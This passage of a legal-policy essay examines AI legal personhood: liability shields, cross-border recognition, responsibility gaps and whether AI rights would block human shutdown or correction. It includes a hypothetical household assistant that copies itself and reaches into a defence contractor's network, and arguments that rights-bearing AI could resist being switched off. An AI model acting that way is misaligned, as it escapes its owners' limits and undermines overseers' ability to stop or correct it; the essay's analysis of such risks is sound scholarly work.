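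The G20 includes both the United States and Argentina and works by consensus, so each could refuse to join a text that threatened its company law. G20 declarations are also not legally binding. Britain could still use the negotiations to ask both governments which human can step in when an AI-managed company goes wrong.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who must oversee AI | Who may answer for harm | Position on AI personality |
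|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody; member states apply it voluntarily | Humans, individually or through public oversight | Natural or legal persons, with ultimate human responsibility | Advises against it |
| EU AI Act | EU states, and providers and deployers within its reach | Natural persons, for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, who may be legal persons | None |
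| Council of Europe convention | States and organisations that ratify it, once in force | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| British proposal | Nobody | Humans | Not specified | None |

The only text that rejects AI personality is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not legally binding. A government that recognised AI systems as persons would face political objections from UNESCO's members, but the binding texts would regulate only what it did after that decision.

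### Recognition across borders

One state's decision can have effects beyond its borders because companies routinely do business where they are not registered. Many countries treat a foreign company as a legal person if it is one under the law of the place where it was formed. Others, traditionally including Germany, apply the law of the company's real seat, the place from which its managers run it.

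EU member states have little choice about accepting companies registered in another member state. A Danish couple registered a company, Centros, in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner, although they wanted to trade only in Denmark. Denmark refused to register a branch, and in 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against it. Under that case law, if one member state allowed companies with no human managers, the others would generally have to accept them. They could impose extra conditions only for strong reasons of public interest, and only as far as necessary.

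No general treaty obliges states to recognise foreign companies. A Hague convention of 1956 would have done so but never entered into force. Some bilateral treaties do. Under a 1954 treaty, for example, Germany recognises the legal status of companies formed in the United States, and the treaty does not make recognition depend on who manages them. A Delaware company with an AI manager would therefore have a good claim to be a legal person in Germany.

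Recognizing an AI system as a person in its own right is more speculative. Chesterman predicts in only one sentence that other states would follow, but an English case from 1991 supports the prediction. A Canadian company had acquired a bronze statue of the god Shiva stolen from a ruined temple in southern India, and the temple was among the claimants. English law does not treat temples as persons, but Indian law does, and the Court of Appeal allowed the temple to sue.

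The case gives only limited support for recognition. A human representative spoke for the temple, and letting the temple recover a stolen statue did not conflict with any English principle. A court would have to accept much more if an AI system conducted its own lawsuit or relied on a foreign statute to resist an inspection. Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017 is no precedent either way. Chesterman counts it among several publicity stunts, and it raised no legal question for foreign courts to decide.

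### Competition for registrations

States earn fees and legal business from companies that register with them, so they have a reason to offer rules that owners like. New Jersey attracted much of America's big business in the 1890s by relaxing its company law, then tightened it in 1913 and lost its lead to Delaware. Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1933 that this race among states had been "one not of diligence but of laxity".

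Europe provided a clearer test after the *Centros* ruling. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner studied company registrations in Britain and found a large increase in companies from other EU states, driven mainly by minimum capital rules and set-up costs in their home countries. Britain's permissive rules led Germany, without any negotiation between the two states, to introduce a type of limited company in 2008 that needs only one euro of capital.

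Something similar has begun with companies run by software. In 2021 Wyoming allowed limited liability companies to register as decentralised autonomous organisations, including ones its statute called "algorithmically managed". Tennessee and the Marshall Islands passed laws for such organisations in 2022, and Utah did so in 2023. In 2024 Utah banned legal personhood for AI, apparently without seeing a contradiction between the two laws. The sequence shows that legislatures copy new company forms quickly, but it doesn't prove that they did so to win registrations.

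Some legal scholars defend this kind of competition, arguing that investors pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so owners have reason to prefer states with good laws. That may be right about rules that protect investors, but it is a poor argument about human control, because much of the harm from an unsupervised AI manager would fall on people who own no shares. Owners who do not bear that harm have no reason to choose a stricter register.

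Competition would be hard to reverse once companies had registered, because they would own property, and their lawyers and creditors would also lose if the companies' legal status were abolished. Chesterman observes that the range of entities recognised as legal persons has rarely shrunk. One option he suggests is an international charter to prevent any single jurisdiction from disrupting the others by granting or denying AI recognition. He also notes that efforts to build global AI institutions have been halting at best, partly because no state wants to miss the benefits of AI.

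### When a state ignores soft law

UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit the Recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it, but does not require them to follow it. Argentina could report that it had considered paragraph 68 and decided not to follow it. The United States was not a member when the others adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, and in July 2025 announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

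An open departure could still weaken the clause. The first government to recognise AI systems as persons would have to explain why it rejected UNESCO's advice. If it faced no consequences, the next would have less to explain, and officials elsewhere would find it harder to cite the Recommendation against a similar proposal at home.

Departures also affect whether the clause could become customary law. Most states do not recognise AI systems as persons, probably because nobody has pressed them to rather than because they believe the law forbids it. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that conduct contrary to a customary rule does not destroy the rule if states generally treat it as a breach. Protests by other states can therefore help preserve an existing rule. Paragraph 68 does not yet reflect one, so protests against a departure could only help one to form.

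This erosion is a prediction, and one state's departure might instead strengthen the norms. A scandal involving an AI legal person in one country could lead others to write UNESCO's advice into binding law. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have already banned legal personality for AI without such a scandal.

### What other states can do about it

Treaties offer better protection than soft law because a state cannot cite its own statutes to excuse a breach. This rule, in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, also covers the laws of a state's regions, so the United States would be responsible under international law for a Delaware statute that breached a US treaty obligation.

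A state can be found in breach under this rule and may still not comply. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated a consular treaty, because police in several states had failed to tell arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their cases. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts, and Texas executed one of the men that year. EU law is more effective at ending a breach, because national judges must set aside a statute that conflicts with the AI Act and the European Commission can take the member state to court.

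Article 27 also applies only if recognition would violate a treaty obligation, and the Council of Europe's convention contains none. The rule would become useful if a future treaty banned AI legal persons or simply required that a natural person remain responsible.

States can refuse recognition where no treaty or EU rule prevents them. Courts in many countries decline to apply foreign law that violates their own basic principles, and a judge could cite UNESCO's advice as evidence of such a principle. Refusal can be a real sanction. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. If the owners of an AI-managed company lost their limited liability in the same way, they would have a strong reason to supervise it.

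If a court refuses to recognize an AI system that another state has made a legal person, a victim cannot sue the system and must find somebody else to sue. A careful court would therefore refuse to let the system assert rights but still allow claims against its assets and the people behind it.

States can also leave the foreign company's status alone and regulate what it does on their territory. They have long done this with ships. Many owners register in countries with light rules, but European ports have jointly inspected foreign ships since 1982. The AI Act takes a similar approach. As the law firm Freshfields explains, it applies to businesses outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it.

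### An AI-managed recruiter in the EU

Suppose an AI-managed company registers in a state outside the EU whose law does not require it to have human managers or staff. The company has developed software that ranks job applicants, and a hospital in Munich pays it to shortlist nurses. The software runs on the company's servers abroad, and the hospital receives only the rankings.

The AI Act would apply, because Article 2 covers providers and deployers in third countries when the output of their system is used in the Union. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes almost the same arrangement and says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention. The company is the provider because it developed the software and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer because it runs the software under its own authority, and having an AI manager does not exempt it from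 either role.

As deployer, the company must assign at least one competent natural person to oversee the rankings. The AI manager cannot take on this task or give it to another AI system, even if its home state had made it a legal person, because it would still not be a natural person. A company whose home state lets it operate without humans would therefore need at least one in order to serve the hospital.

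The overseer might have little independence, because the AI manager would hire her and could dismiss her. The Act requires her to have "authority", which should mean she can reject a ranking without the manager's approval. AI systems that decide whether to end someone's work contract are also on the high-risk list, so the manager would arguably need a human overseer too. But if the first overseer works in the company's home state, the manager's decision to dismiss her takes effect outside the EU, and the Act may not cover it.

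Enforcement is the weakest point. The company must cooperate with the authorities if they suspect that the software discriminates against older nurses, and it must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it presents a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But its money and servers are abroad, and courts usually do not enforce another country's regulatory fines. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they make a high-risk system available on the EU market. This company could argue that it sells only rankings and has never made the system available. Even if it had to appoint a representative, the representative could be another company.

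The authorities would then turn to the hospital, which they can reach. If the hospital had licensed the software and run it in Munich, it would be the deployer and would have to provide its own overseers. Since it only buys rankings, it may have no such duty under the Act. It would still be liable under German equality law for rejecting applicants because of their age, so it would have a reason to check the rankings or change supplier. In that case, human control would come from the hospital, whose legal position does not depend on the company's register.

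If a rejected nurse sued the company itself, the court would have to decide whether to recognize it. If the company's home state had no treaty with Germany, a German court might apply the real seat test, under which a company's seat is the place where its managers put their decisions into effect. It is unclear how to apply this test to an AI manager running on rented servers in several countries. If the court found that the seat was in Germany, the owner could be personally liable. The 1954 treaty would probably protect the owner of a Delaware company from that liability.

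Most of the AI Act's protection has also not taken effect. According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, the oversight rule applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, the nurse's best protection is EU data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention when a solely automated decision significantly affects them. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a hospital that simply followed the rankings could not avoid the rule by pointing out that its staff had sent the rejection letters.

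## Whether responsibility would move from people to machines

If the rejected nurse won her case against the AI-managed recruiter, she could collect damages only if the company had money. Critics of AI personality expect owners to leave such entities with very little, so that a machine is responsible in name while victims bear most of the losses. This is premise 4 of the argument, that the new legal person would take over people's responsibility rather than share it.

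### Why critics expect displacement

In 2017, when the European Parliament was considering electronic persons, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use an AI legal person to escape the consequences of their own conduct, and that the AI could violate people's rights without anyone being able to hold it to account. Nobody can jail an AI, and if it has no money, it cannot compensate the people it harms.

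They compare this with the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that bought tin to support the price. When the price collapsed in 1985, the council could not pay its banks and brokers. The creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the council alone. The judges had no precedent for making the members of such an entity pay, and they declined to create one. The states later paid part of the debt in a settlement that no court had ordered.

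In rare cases, courts make shareholders pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubted that this would work for an advanced robot, because there might be no human directing the robot.

Brakel compares an AI legal person to a subsidiary. A firm could set one up, let it take risks that the firm would not take itself, and let it fail when something went wrong. But a firm can already put a dangerous AI system into an ordinary subsidiary, so AI personality would worsen the displacement of responsibility only if it made this tactic cheaper or more effective.

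According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and put little money in each. He adds that many run on the same underlying model, so one defect can cause harm across all of them at once.

### A worked example

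Suppose a maker builds an AI system that runs a refrigerated warehouse. The law lets the maker set up a legal person for the system, and the maker puts $100,000 into its account. One night the system lets ammonia escape, causing $10 million of harm to the neighbours. What they recover depends on the liability rule:

- **No shield.** The maker must pay whatever the entity cannot, as partners do in a Scottish partnership. The neighbours recover the full $10 million, of which $9.9 million comes from the maker.
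- **Shield.** Only the entity is liable. The neighbours recover $100,000, or one cent for each dollar of harm, and the maker pays nothing more.
- **Shield with compulsory insurance.** The law requires a policy that covers $5 million of harm. The neighbours recover $5.1 million, and the maker pays only the premium.
- **Shield with liability kept on the maker.** The entity's ordinary creditors, such as its electricity supplier, cannot collect from the maker, but people harmed by the system can. The neighbours again recover $10 million, including $9.9 million from the maker.

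The rule also affects how carefully the maker supervises the system. Suppose a leak would cause a $10 million loss and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, and an engineer could prevent it with checks that cost $4,000 a year. The checks avoid an expected loss of $10,000 a year, so a maker without a liability shield would pay for them. A shielded maker risks only the $100,000 in the entity's account, an expected loss of $100 a year, and would save money by dismissing the engineer.

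Insurance may restore the incentive. A premium that just covered the expected claims would be $5,000 a year. If the insurer can see whether the engineer is doing the checks and reduces the premium accordingly, the maker will keep the engineer. If the insurer cannot tell, the maker has no more reason to keep the engineer than it would with a liability shield and no insurance. The engineer provides the human oversight in this example, so a liability shield can end that oversight even if the law on oversight stays the same.

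### One defect in a hundred entities

Suppose the maker now sells the system to 100 warehouse firms. Each firm sets up its own entity with $100,000, and a faulty update makes all 100 systems leak on the same night. The leaks cause $1 billion in harm, but the entities hold $10 million in total.

Without a shield, each firm owes the $9.9 million that its entity cannot pay. Victims recover everything if the firms have the money, but the maker that caused the defect pays nothing unless somebody has a separate claim against it. With a shield, victims again recover one cent for each dollar of harm.

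With compulsory insurance, the victims are entitled to $510 million, but the insurers might not have that much. If leaks happened independently, an insurer covering all 100 warehouses would expect one claim of $5 million about every ten years. With a shared defect, it can expect centuries without a claim and then claims of $500 million in one night. The average cost is $500,000 a year either way, but with a shared defect the insurer can no longer use the premiums from 99 safe warehouses to pay for one accident.

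Rules on insurers' capital may not help. Zucca points to a standard under which an insurer needs enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. In this example, the standard would require about $5 million of capital against independent leaks but none against the shared defect, which causes a disaster only once in a thousand years. The insurer therefore has little reason to make anyone prevent that disaster, even though it is the worse of the two.

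If the maker stays liable, it would owe $990 million. A maker worth $300 million would go bankrupt, and the victims would recover $310 million. Its shareholders would lose only their investment, because the maker is a company too. Zucca therefore proposes that developers be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it.

| Rule | One entity: victims recover | One entity: maker pays | 100 entities: victims recover | 100 entities: maker pays |
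|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $10 million | $9.9 million | $1 billion, if the owners can pay | Nothing, without a separate claim |
| Shield | $100,000 | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing |
| Shield with insurance | $5.1 million | The premium | $510 million, if the insurers can pay | Nothing |
| Shield with liability kept on the maker | $10 million | $9.9 million | $1 billion, or $310 million if the maker has only $300 million | $990 million, or all it has |

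The amounts the maker pays exclude the $100,000 it put into the single entity's account. With 100 entities, the warehouse firms fund the accounts and pay the insurance premiums.

Zucca compares the arrangement with securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans to investors but must usually keep at least 5% of the risk. A 5% share of the $990 million that the entities cannot pay would be $49.5 million. But Zucca concludes that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the unpaid loss, or the full harm its defects cause if nobody can observe its safety work. This conclusion comes from economic theory, and no market in AI entities exists. The reasoning is still straightforward, because only the developer can fix a defect in the model.

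### Splitting a business to avoid liability

An owner can also reduce what victims recover by splitting one business into many legal persons. Suppose a company with $10 million runs 100 delivery robots, and one of them causes an accident that costs $10 million. The company can pay in full. If the owner instead makes each robot a separate legal person with $100,000, the victims recover only $100,000. Grouping the robots in fives would give each entity $500,000, which would still leave 95% of the harm unpaid. A minimum capital requirement for each entity therefore achieves little unless it is high.

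New York taxi owners divided their fleets this way using ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian sued after being hit by a cab. The cab's fleet was divided among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that dividing the fleet was not enough to make the man behind the companies personally liable, though it let the pedestrian amend his complaint.

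*How to Count AIs*, which proposes companies run by AI systems and owned by humans, plays down this danger. It argues that registration and capital requirements would make each new entity costly, and that splitting a business would make it harder to run. It notes that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But the taxi owners found splitting worthwhile, and an AI manager could make it easier by doing the paperwork for a hundred companies.

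Zucca proposes adding up liability across all the entities that one owner controls. The victims of the delivery robot could then claim against the full $10 million. This would not have helped the warehouses' neighbours, because each of the 100 entities had a different owner. A law that deals with both cases needs rules on common ownership and on the maker's liability.

### Whether liability could deter the AI system

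Even if liability moved to the machine, it might still prevent harm if the machine responded to it. Brakel says nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system is anything like fining a person.

*How to Count AIs* is more confident that liability can deter AI systems. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so one that manages a company has a reason to avoid damages that would drain the company's account. It only has to plan ahead and take costs into account, which systems that run businesses must do anyway. It need not be conscious or care about the law. The proposal gives each AI manager a digital key to the company's assets. A manager that shares the key with a reckless system risks losing all those assets, so it has a reason to supervise the other systems it uses.

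The threat of losing the company's assets could plausibly deter an AI manager, but this depends on how much the company owns. If the company holds $100,000, the AI loses the same amount whether it causes $100,000 of harm or $10 million. It loses even less if it can continue its work through another entity. A company that owns almost nothing therefore has too little to deter the AI or compensate victims.

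Even if the machine could be deterred, that would not amount to human control. A system that avoids accidents to protect its budget may be safe, but it is responding to its own reasons rather than those of the people around it.

### Gaps that exist already

Supporters of AI personality reply that responsibility is often missing already, so recognition would not take it away from anyone. Matthias gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that people can fairly be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. A manufacturer normally passes control of a machine to its operator by specifying in the manual how the machine will behave. But if the machine keeps learning after the sale, neither can predict its behaviour.

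One of his examples is a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. Another is a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. The manufacturer could not have foreseen either event, and the owner only switched the machine on.

A responsibility gap does not by itself support legal personality for AI. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines, so it must change its moral practice and laws. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow found a similar gap for autonomous weapons, because neither the programmer nor the commander could fairly be held responsible for a war crime and the machine could not be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

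Matthias's argument also applies better to blame than to compensation, though he mostly treats the two together, because the law often makes people pay for things they could not control. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay compensation for an unexpected bite.

The injured child could claim under the EU's new product liability directive without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the robot. The executive would get nothing, because the directive covers injury and damage to property or data but not missed business. The gap is wider in the United States, where no jurisdiction has enacted strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

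Giving an AI legal personality and its own assets could fill these gaps in compensation, but so could making the operator liable without fault. Neither would make anyone blameworthy for the child's injury if nobody could have prevented it.

### When a new defendant would help

Legal personality for AI would be most useful where victims cannot find a human to sue. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult AI systems from several companies, and one of the systems involved starts using a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist when the FBI arrives, and nobody can tell which one authorised the connection. If each system had to act through a registered company, the system's digital signature would identify the company, and a public register would name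 the company's human owner.

Legal personality could strengthen human responsibility in this way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats personhood mainly as a tool for solving practical problems. In the household example, though, most of the benefit comes from the register. A legislature could require AI agents to carry a signature that names a responsible human without making the agents legal persons.

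The law also allows actions against property itself, which let a court decide what happens to the property even if its owner is unknown or absent. Alexander and colleagues mention *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the wine appears to be the defendant, although the court did not treat the casks as persons. Legislators could similarly let victims claim against the money and computers that an AI system uses. Legal personality is more useful if the system also has to sign contracts, hold insurance and stay in business for years.

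### What company law shows

A company and its officers can both be liable for the same harm, and officers can be guilty of offenses they did not order. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had left sanitation to his staff, but his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation.

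Chesterman objects that the comparison with companies may fail because people often cannot trace an AI system's decisions to a human. Brakel adds that they can trace every decision of a company to a human director, but in a large company nobody may know who made a particular decision, and courts can hold the company responsible without finding out. Still, an ordinary company has people whom a court can question and shareholders can dismiss. A company run entirely by software may have no such people.

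In *Park*, the company president's guilt depended on his authority, not on any decision he had made about rats. A statute could therefore require every AI-managed company to appoint a person with the power to stop the system, and punish that person for failing to use it. The power would have to be real, because the *Park* rule excuses people who were powerless to prevent the violation. An appointed person who cannot follow what the AI manager is doing might have a good defence.

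Excusing people who lack control can also give them a reason to give up control. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post, criticises proposals under which an AI system would take on more liability as it became more autonomous. Suppose a model tells a user how to take down the local electricity grid. Under such a rule, the developer would be liable if the model had little autonomy but might escape liability if it had a great deal. Developers could then reduce their legal risk by building systems that are harder to control, contrary to the international texts.

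*How to Count AIs* accepts limited liability for the human owners of AI-run companies, with exceptions. Owners could lose their protection if they put too little money into the company, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. Anyone who ordered a harmful act or negligently built the system would remain liable for what they did. The paper argues that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nobody. But even if this liability did not make owners more careful, it would give them a reason not to run a system whose risks exceed its benefits.

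### How people divide blame

Makers who are liable by law might still avoid being held responsible if jurors prefer to blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI.

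Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants did so more often in the two stories where the deployer had also contributed to the harm (37% and 40% of answers) than in the two where it had not (10% and 16%). The researchers then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

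In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the fault went to the victim or the user. If refusing personality to AI kept responsibility with the company behind it, that share should have gone to the deployer. Part of the shift is arithmetic, because everyone's percentage tends to rise when one party drops out. But even with an adjustment for that, 26 of 95 answers moved extra fault to the victim or the user.

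Two participants' answers show how this could affect compensation. In a story about a leaked manuscript, both first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After hearing that the AI could not be at fault, one participant moved the AI's entire share to the deployer. The victim, still 10% at fault, would recover $90,000 of a $100,000 loss. The other participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and reduced the deployer's to 30%. The victim would then recover $75,000, and the deployer would owe less than under the original split.

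Now suppose the AI is a legal person with no money and keeps its 15% share. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim recovers $75,000. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, so the deployer would have to cover the AI's share and the victim would recover $90,000. The victim can thus suffer the same loss whether or not the law recognises the AI, but if it does, joint liability can prevent that loss. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

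The experiment is limited because participants read short stories and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. It still gives some reason to doubt Brakel's claim that treating AI systems as tools makes the companies that create them responsible.

Other experiments suggest that people respond to how independently a machine seems to act. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI system work together, responsibility shifts towards the human, because people see the AI as constrained by its role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used scenarios in which a human and an AI system carried out a hack together, and varied which of them gave the instructions and which did the hacking. When the instructions left a medium degree of autonomy, participants put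 more blame on the one that did the hacking, whether human or AI.

These results suggest that blame could shift from people to machines as AI systems become more autonomous, even if they never gain legal personality. None of the experiments tested whether calling an AI system a legal person would speed up this shift.

The public also seems to want to punish AI systems without letting them own assets. In two studies with 3,559 participants, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020), people expressed both preferences, although they did not think punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved. A legislature that followed both preferences would create a defendant that people could blame but that had no assets to pay damages.

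### Which legal terms displace liability

A statute that only declared AI systems to be legal persons would not release a careless maker from liability. Under ordinary rules, one person's liability does not cancel another's, so a victim could sue both the maker and the AI system. The owner's liability is less certain, because a court might treat the new entity like a company. The owner would then have limited liability unless the statute provided otherwise, and the Tin Council case suggests that courts may not rule in the victims' favour if the statute doesn't address the question.

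Legal personality could also weaken product liability. A manufacturer might argue that an AI system recognised as a person is no longer a product, so the rules on defective products do not apply to it. No court has had to decide this. The problem should not arise for an AI-managed company, because the company is the legal person and the software remains a product that it uses. A legislature that recognised the system itself could prevent the argument by stating that the system's maker remains liable as a manufacturer.

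Under employment law, employers usually answer for their employees' negligence, so a second legal person can increase the liability of the first. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If the law treated an AI system like an employee, the system's share of the fault would likewise go to the company that deployed it.

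Other proposals would deliberately shift liability away from people. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes one that would make the AI system a legal person with compulsory insurance and hold its human creators liable only for egregious conduct. The maker that saved $4,000 by dismissing the engineer was careless, but a court might not call that egregious. Drafters can also fail to shift liability as they intend. Delaware's proposal is meant to shield owners, but the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether it would, as Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities*.

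Premise 4 is therefore true of some statutes and false of others. Recognizing an AI system as a legal person moves liability away from people if the statute shields owners, requires little capital and limits the maker's liability, or if each defendant pays only its own share. Recognition adds a defendant if the maker and operator remain jointly liable with the AI system and the law counts all entities under common control together. These rules govern compensation, and a statute could adopt any of them without changing who is guilty of a war crime.

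Compensating victims in full is not enough to protect human control, because a generous insurance fund could pay every victim and still leave the maker with no financial reason to keep the engineer. A legislature could avoid this by letting the fund pay victims first and then recover the money from any careless maker or operator. The neighbours would not have to wait for a long trial over fault, and the engineer's checks would still be worth $4,000 a year to the maker.

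## Whether legal rights for AI would stop people from intervening

An engineer who finds ammonia leaking from a warehouse run by an AI system must be able to stop the system, and later correct it or take it out of service. Liability rules affect whether anyone pays her to be there. If the system had legal rights, she might also have to ask whether she was allowed to intervene.

### How a right could get in the way

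Critics of AI rights start from the premise that people control an AI system only if they can stop, alter and withdraw it. Under civilian rules on human oversight, people should be able to correct or stop a system, and the drafts on autonomous weapons call for timely deactivation.

Critics also argue that a right restricts what other people may do to its holder. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, conclude that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. In a summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel writes that AI rights inherently mean a loss of control because the purpose of rights is freedom from control.

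Different rights would create different obstacles for an engineer trying to stop an AI system during an ammonia leak. A right to continued existence would forbid her employer to delete the system. A right to property could let the system own the servers it runs on, so she would need its permission or a court order to unplug them. A right to a hearing might delay her while the ammonia spread, because she would have to persuade a judge before stopping the system.

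Even a right that doesn't initially stop people from intervening might lead to others that do. Hoel expects some AI systems to use almost any right to move step by step towards full personhood, because people readily see them as human and the systems can argue for themselves. He gives the right to vote as an example of where this could end. Because AI systems can be copied, they would soon outnumber human voters if they had that right.

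The history of companies partly supports this prediction. American companies owned property and signed contracts long before the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that they could spend unlimited sums on election advertising. But companies still cannot vote. Each new right required a decision by a court or legislature, and people could likewise refuse to give AI systems further rights.

Rights also differ in strength. In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished entitlements that nobody may take without the holder's consent from those that others may take if they pay. If the warehouse's owner only owed the system damages for a needless shutdown, the engineer could still press the button. The critics' argument applies fully only to rights that forbid an intervention or delay it too long.

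Some supporters of AI rights share much of this concern. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has written a book defending such rights, concedes in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections would hamper efforts to shut off, test, confine or modify AI systems.

### Public figures who share the worry

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names four prominent people who have warned that AI rights would make it harder to shut AI systems down. One is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who told The Guardian in December 2025 that such rights would mean people were "not allowed to shut them down". Another is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and argued in 2025 that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person". In September 2026 he published a warning about "model welfare", the idea that AI systems may have interests that deserve protection.

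The other two are the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who shared a panel in Davos in January 2026. The title of a published account of the panel calls granting robots rights and then making superintelligence "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

The people giving these warnings are not all independent of one another. Tegmark and Aguirre both help lead the Future of Life Institute, which published Brakel's essay against AI personality and led a March 2026 declaration calling for a ban. Their warnings are predictions about what the law would forbid, so they can be tested against how courts treat dangerous people.

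### Companies that AI systems run

Hoel sees running a company as a shortcut to rights for AI. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, and he argues that an AI running one would inherit them all, including the right to spend money on elections.

An AI manager would decide how to use many of a company's rights from day to day, though the rights would still legally belong to the company. It could pay for political advertising unless the company's internal rules forbade it. It could also turn away inspectors who came without a warrant, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that businesses generally may.

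Alexander and Simon think companies raise no off-switch problem, because a state that creates a company can also dissolve it. But dissolution ends only the company's legal existence, and its AI manager keeps running until somebody stops the servers. Dissolution can also be slow and uncertain. New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association in August 2020, and a judge refused in March 2022. Delaware's draft addresses the software more directly by requiring that the owner be able to terminate the agent.

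### The case for a reversible off-switch

Alexander and Simon focus on the hardest case for their position, an AI system with the status of a natural person. They do not advocate building systems that would merit this status, and they offer their proposal as a plan B in case a ban on such systems fails or is never enacted. To qualify, a system would have to reason, govern itself, keep one identity over time and perhaps be conscious. It would also have to act reliably on moral principles and keep promises. A system that nobody could align with human values would probably not qualify, so its owner could switch it off like any other object.

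Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system and saves its current state and its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A kill-switch destroys the system. Alexander and Simon assume that an AI person would have a fundamental right to "continuity of existence", which would protect it from permanent deletion. Suspension would not violate that right, because the system would still exist and could resume where it stopped. It would restrict only the system's liberty, as governments restrict the liberty of people in quarantine, in psychiatric hospitals or in jail awaiting trial. A suspended system would lose less than these people do, because it would not age or experience the wait.

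If AI systems had legal rights, humans would still keep their rights to life and security, which states have a duty to protect. When rights conflict, many courts ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder one would achieve it. If suspending the warehouse system stops the leak, deleting the system is unnecessary. Suspension would therefore be easy to justify under this test, but deletion would be hard to justify as long as suspension is available and safe.

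American courts use a separate test to decide how much of a hearing someone is owed. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits. Courts weigh the interest the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much additional safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. If the warehouse system is suspended by mistake, it loses some time, and restarting it ends the harm. With lives at risk, the hearing can wait until after the suspension. A mistaken deletion can't be undone, so the hearing would normally have to come first.

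Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure in which a specialised AI without personhood would monitor AI persons and suspend any that showed agreed signs of danger. They suggest using Scientist AI, a design by Bengio's organisation LawZero that combines high intelligence with few goals and little power to act. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent the system had chosen in advance would represent it. The board could restore the system or keep it suspended, subject to regular review and appeal. A system that had already done serious harm would stand trial, and a sentence of deletion would require the same safeguards as a death sentence.

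They claim that an off-switch would be at least as feasible under this arrangement as for AI systems without rights. The owner would have more paperwork, but the system would have less reason to resist. Three situations show where that claim holds and where it is doubtful.

### An emergency stop within seconds

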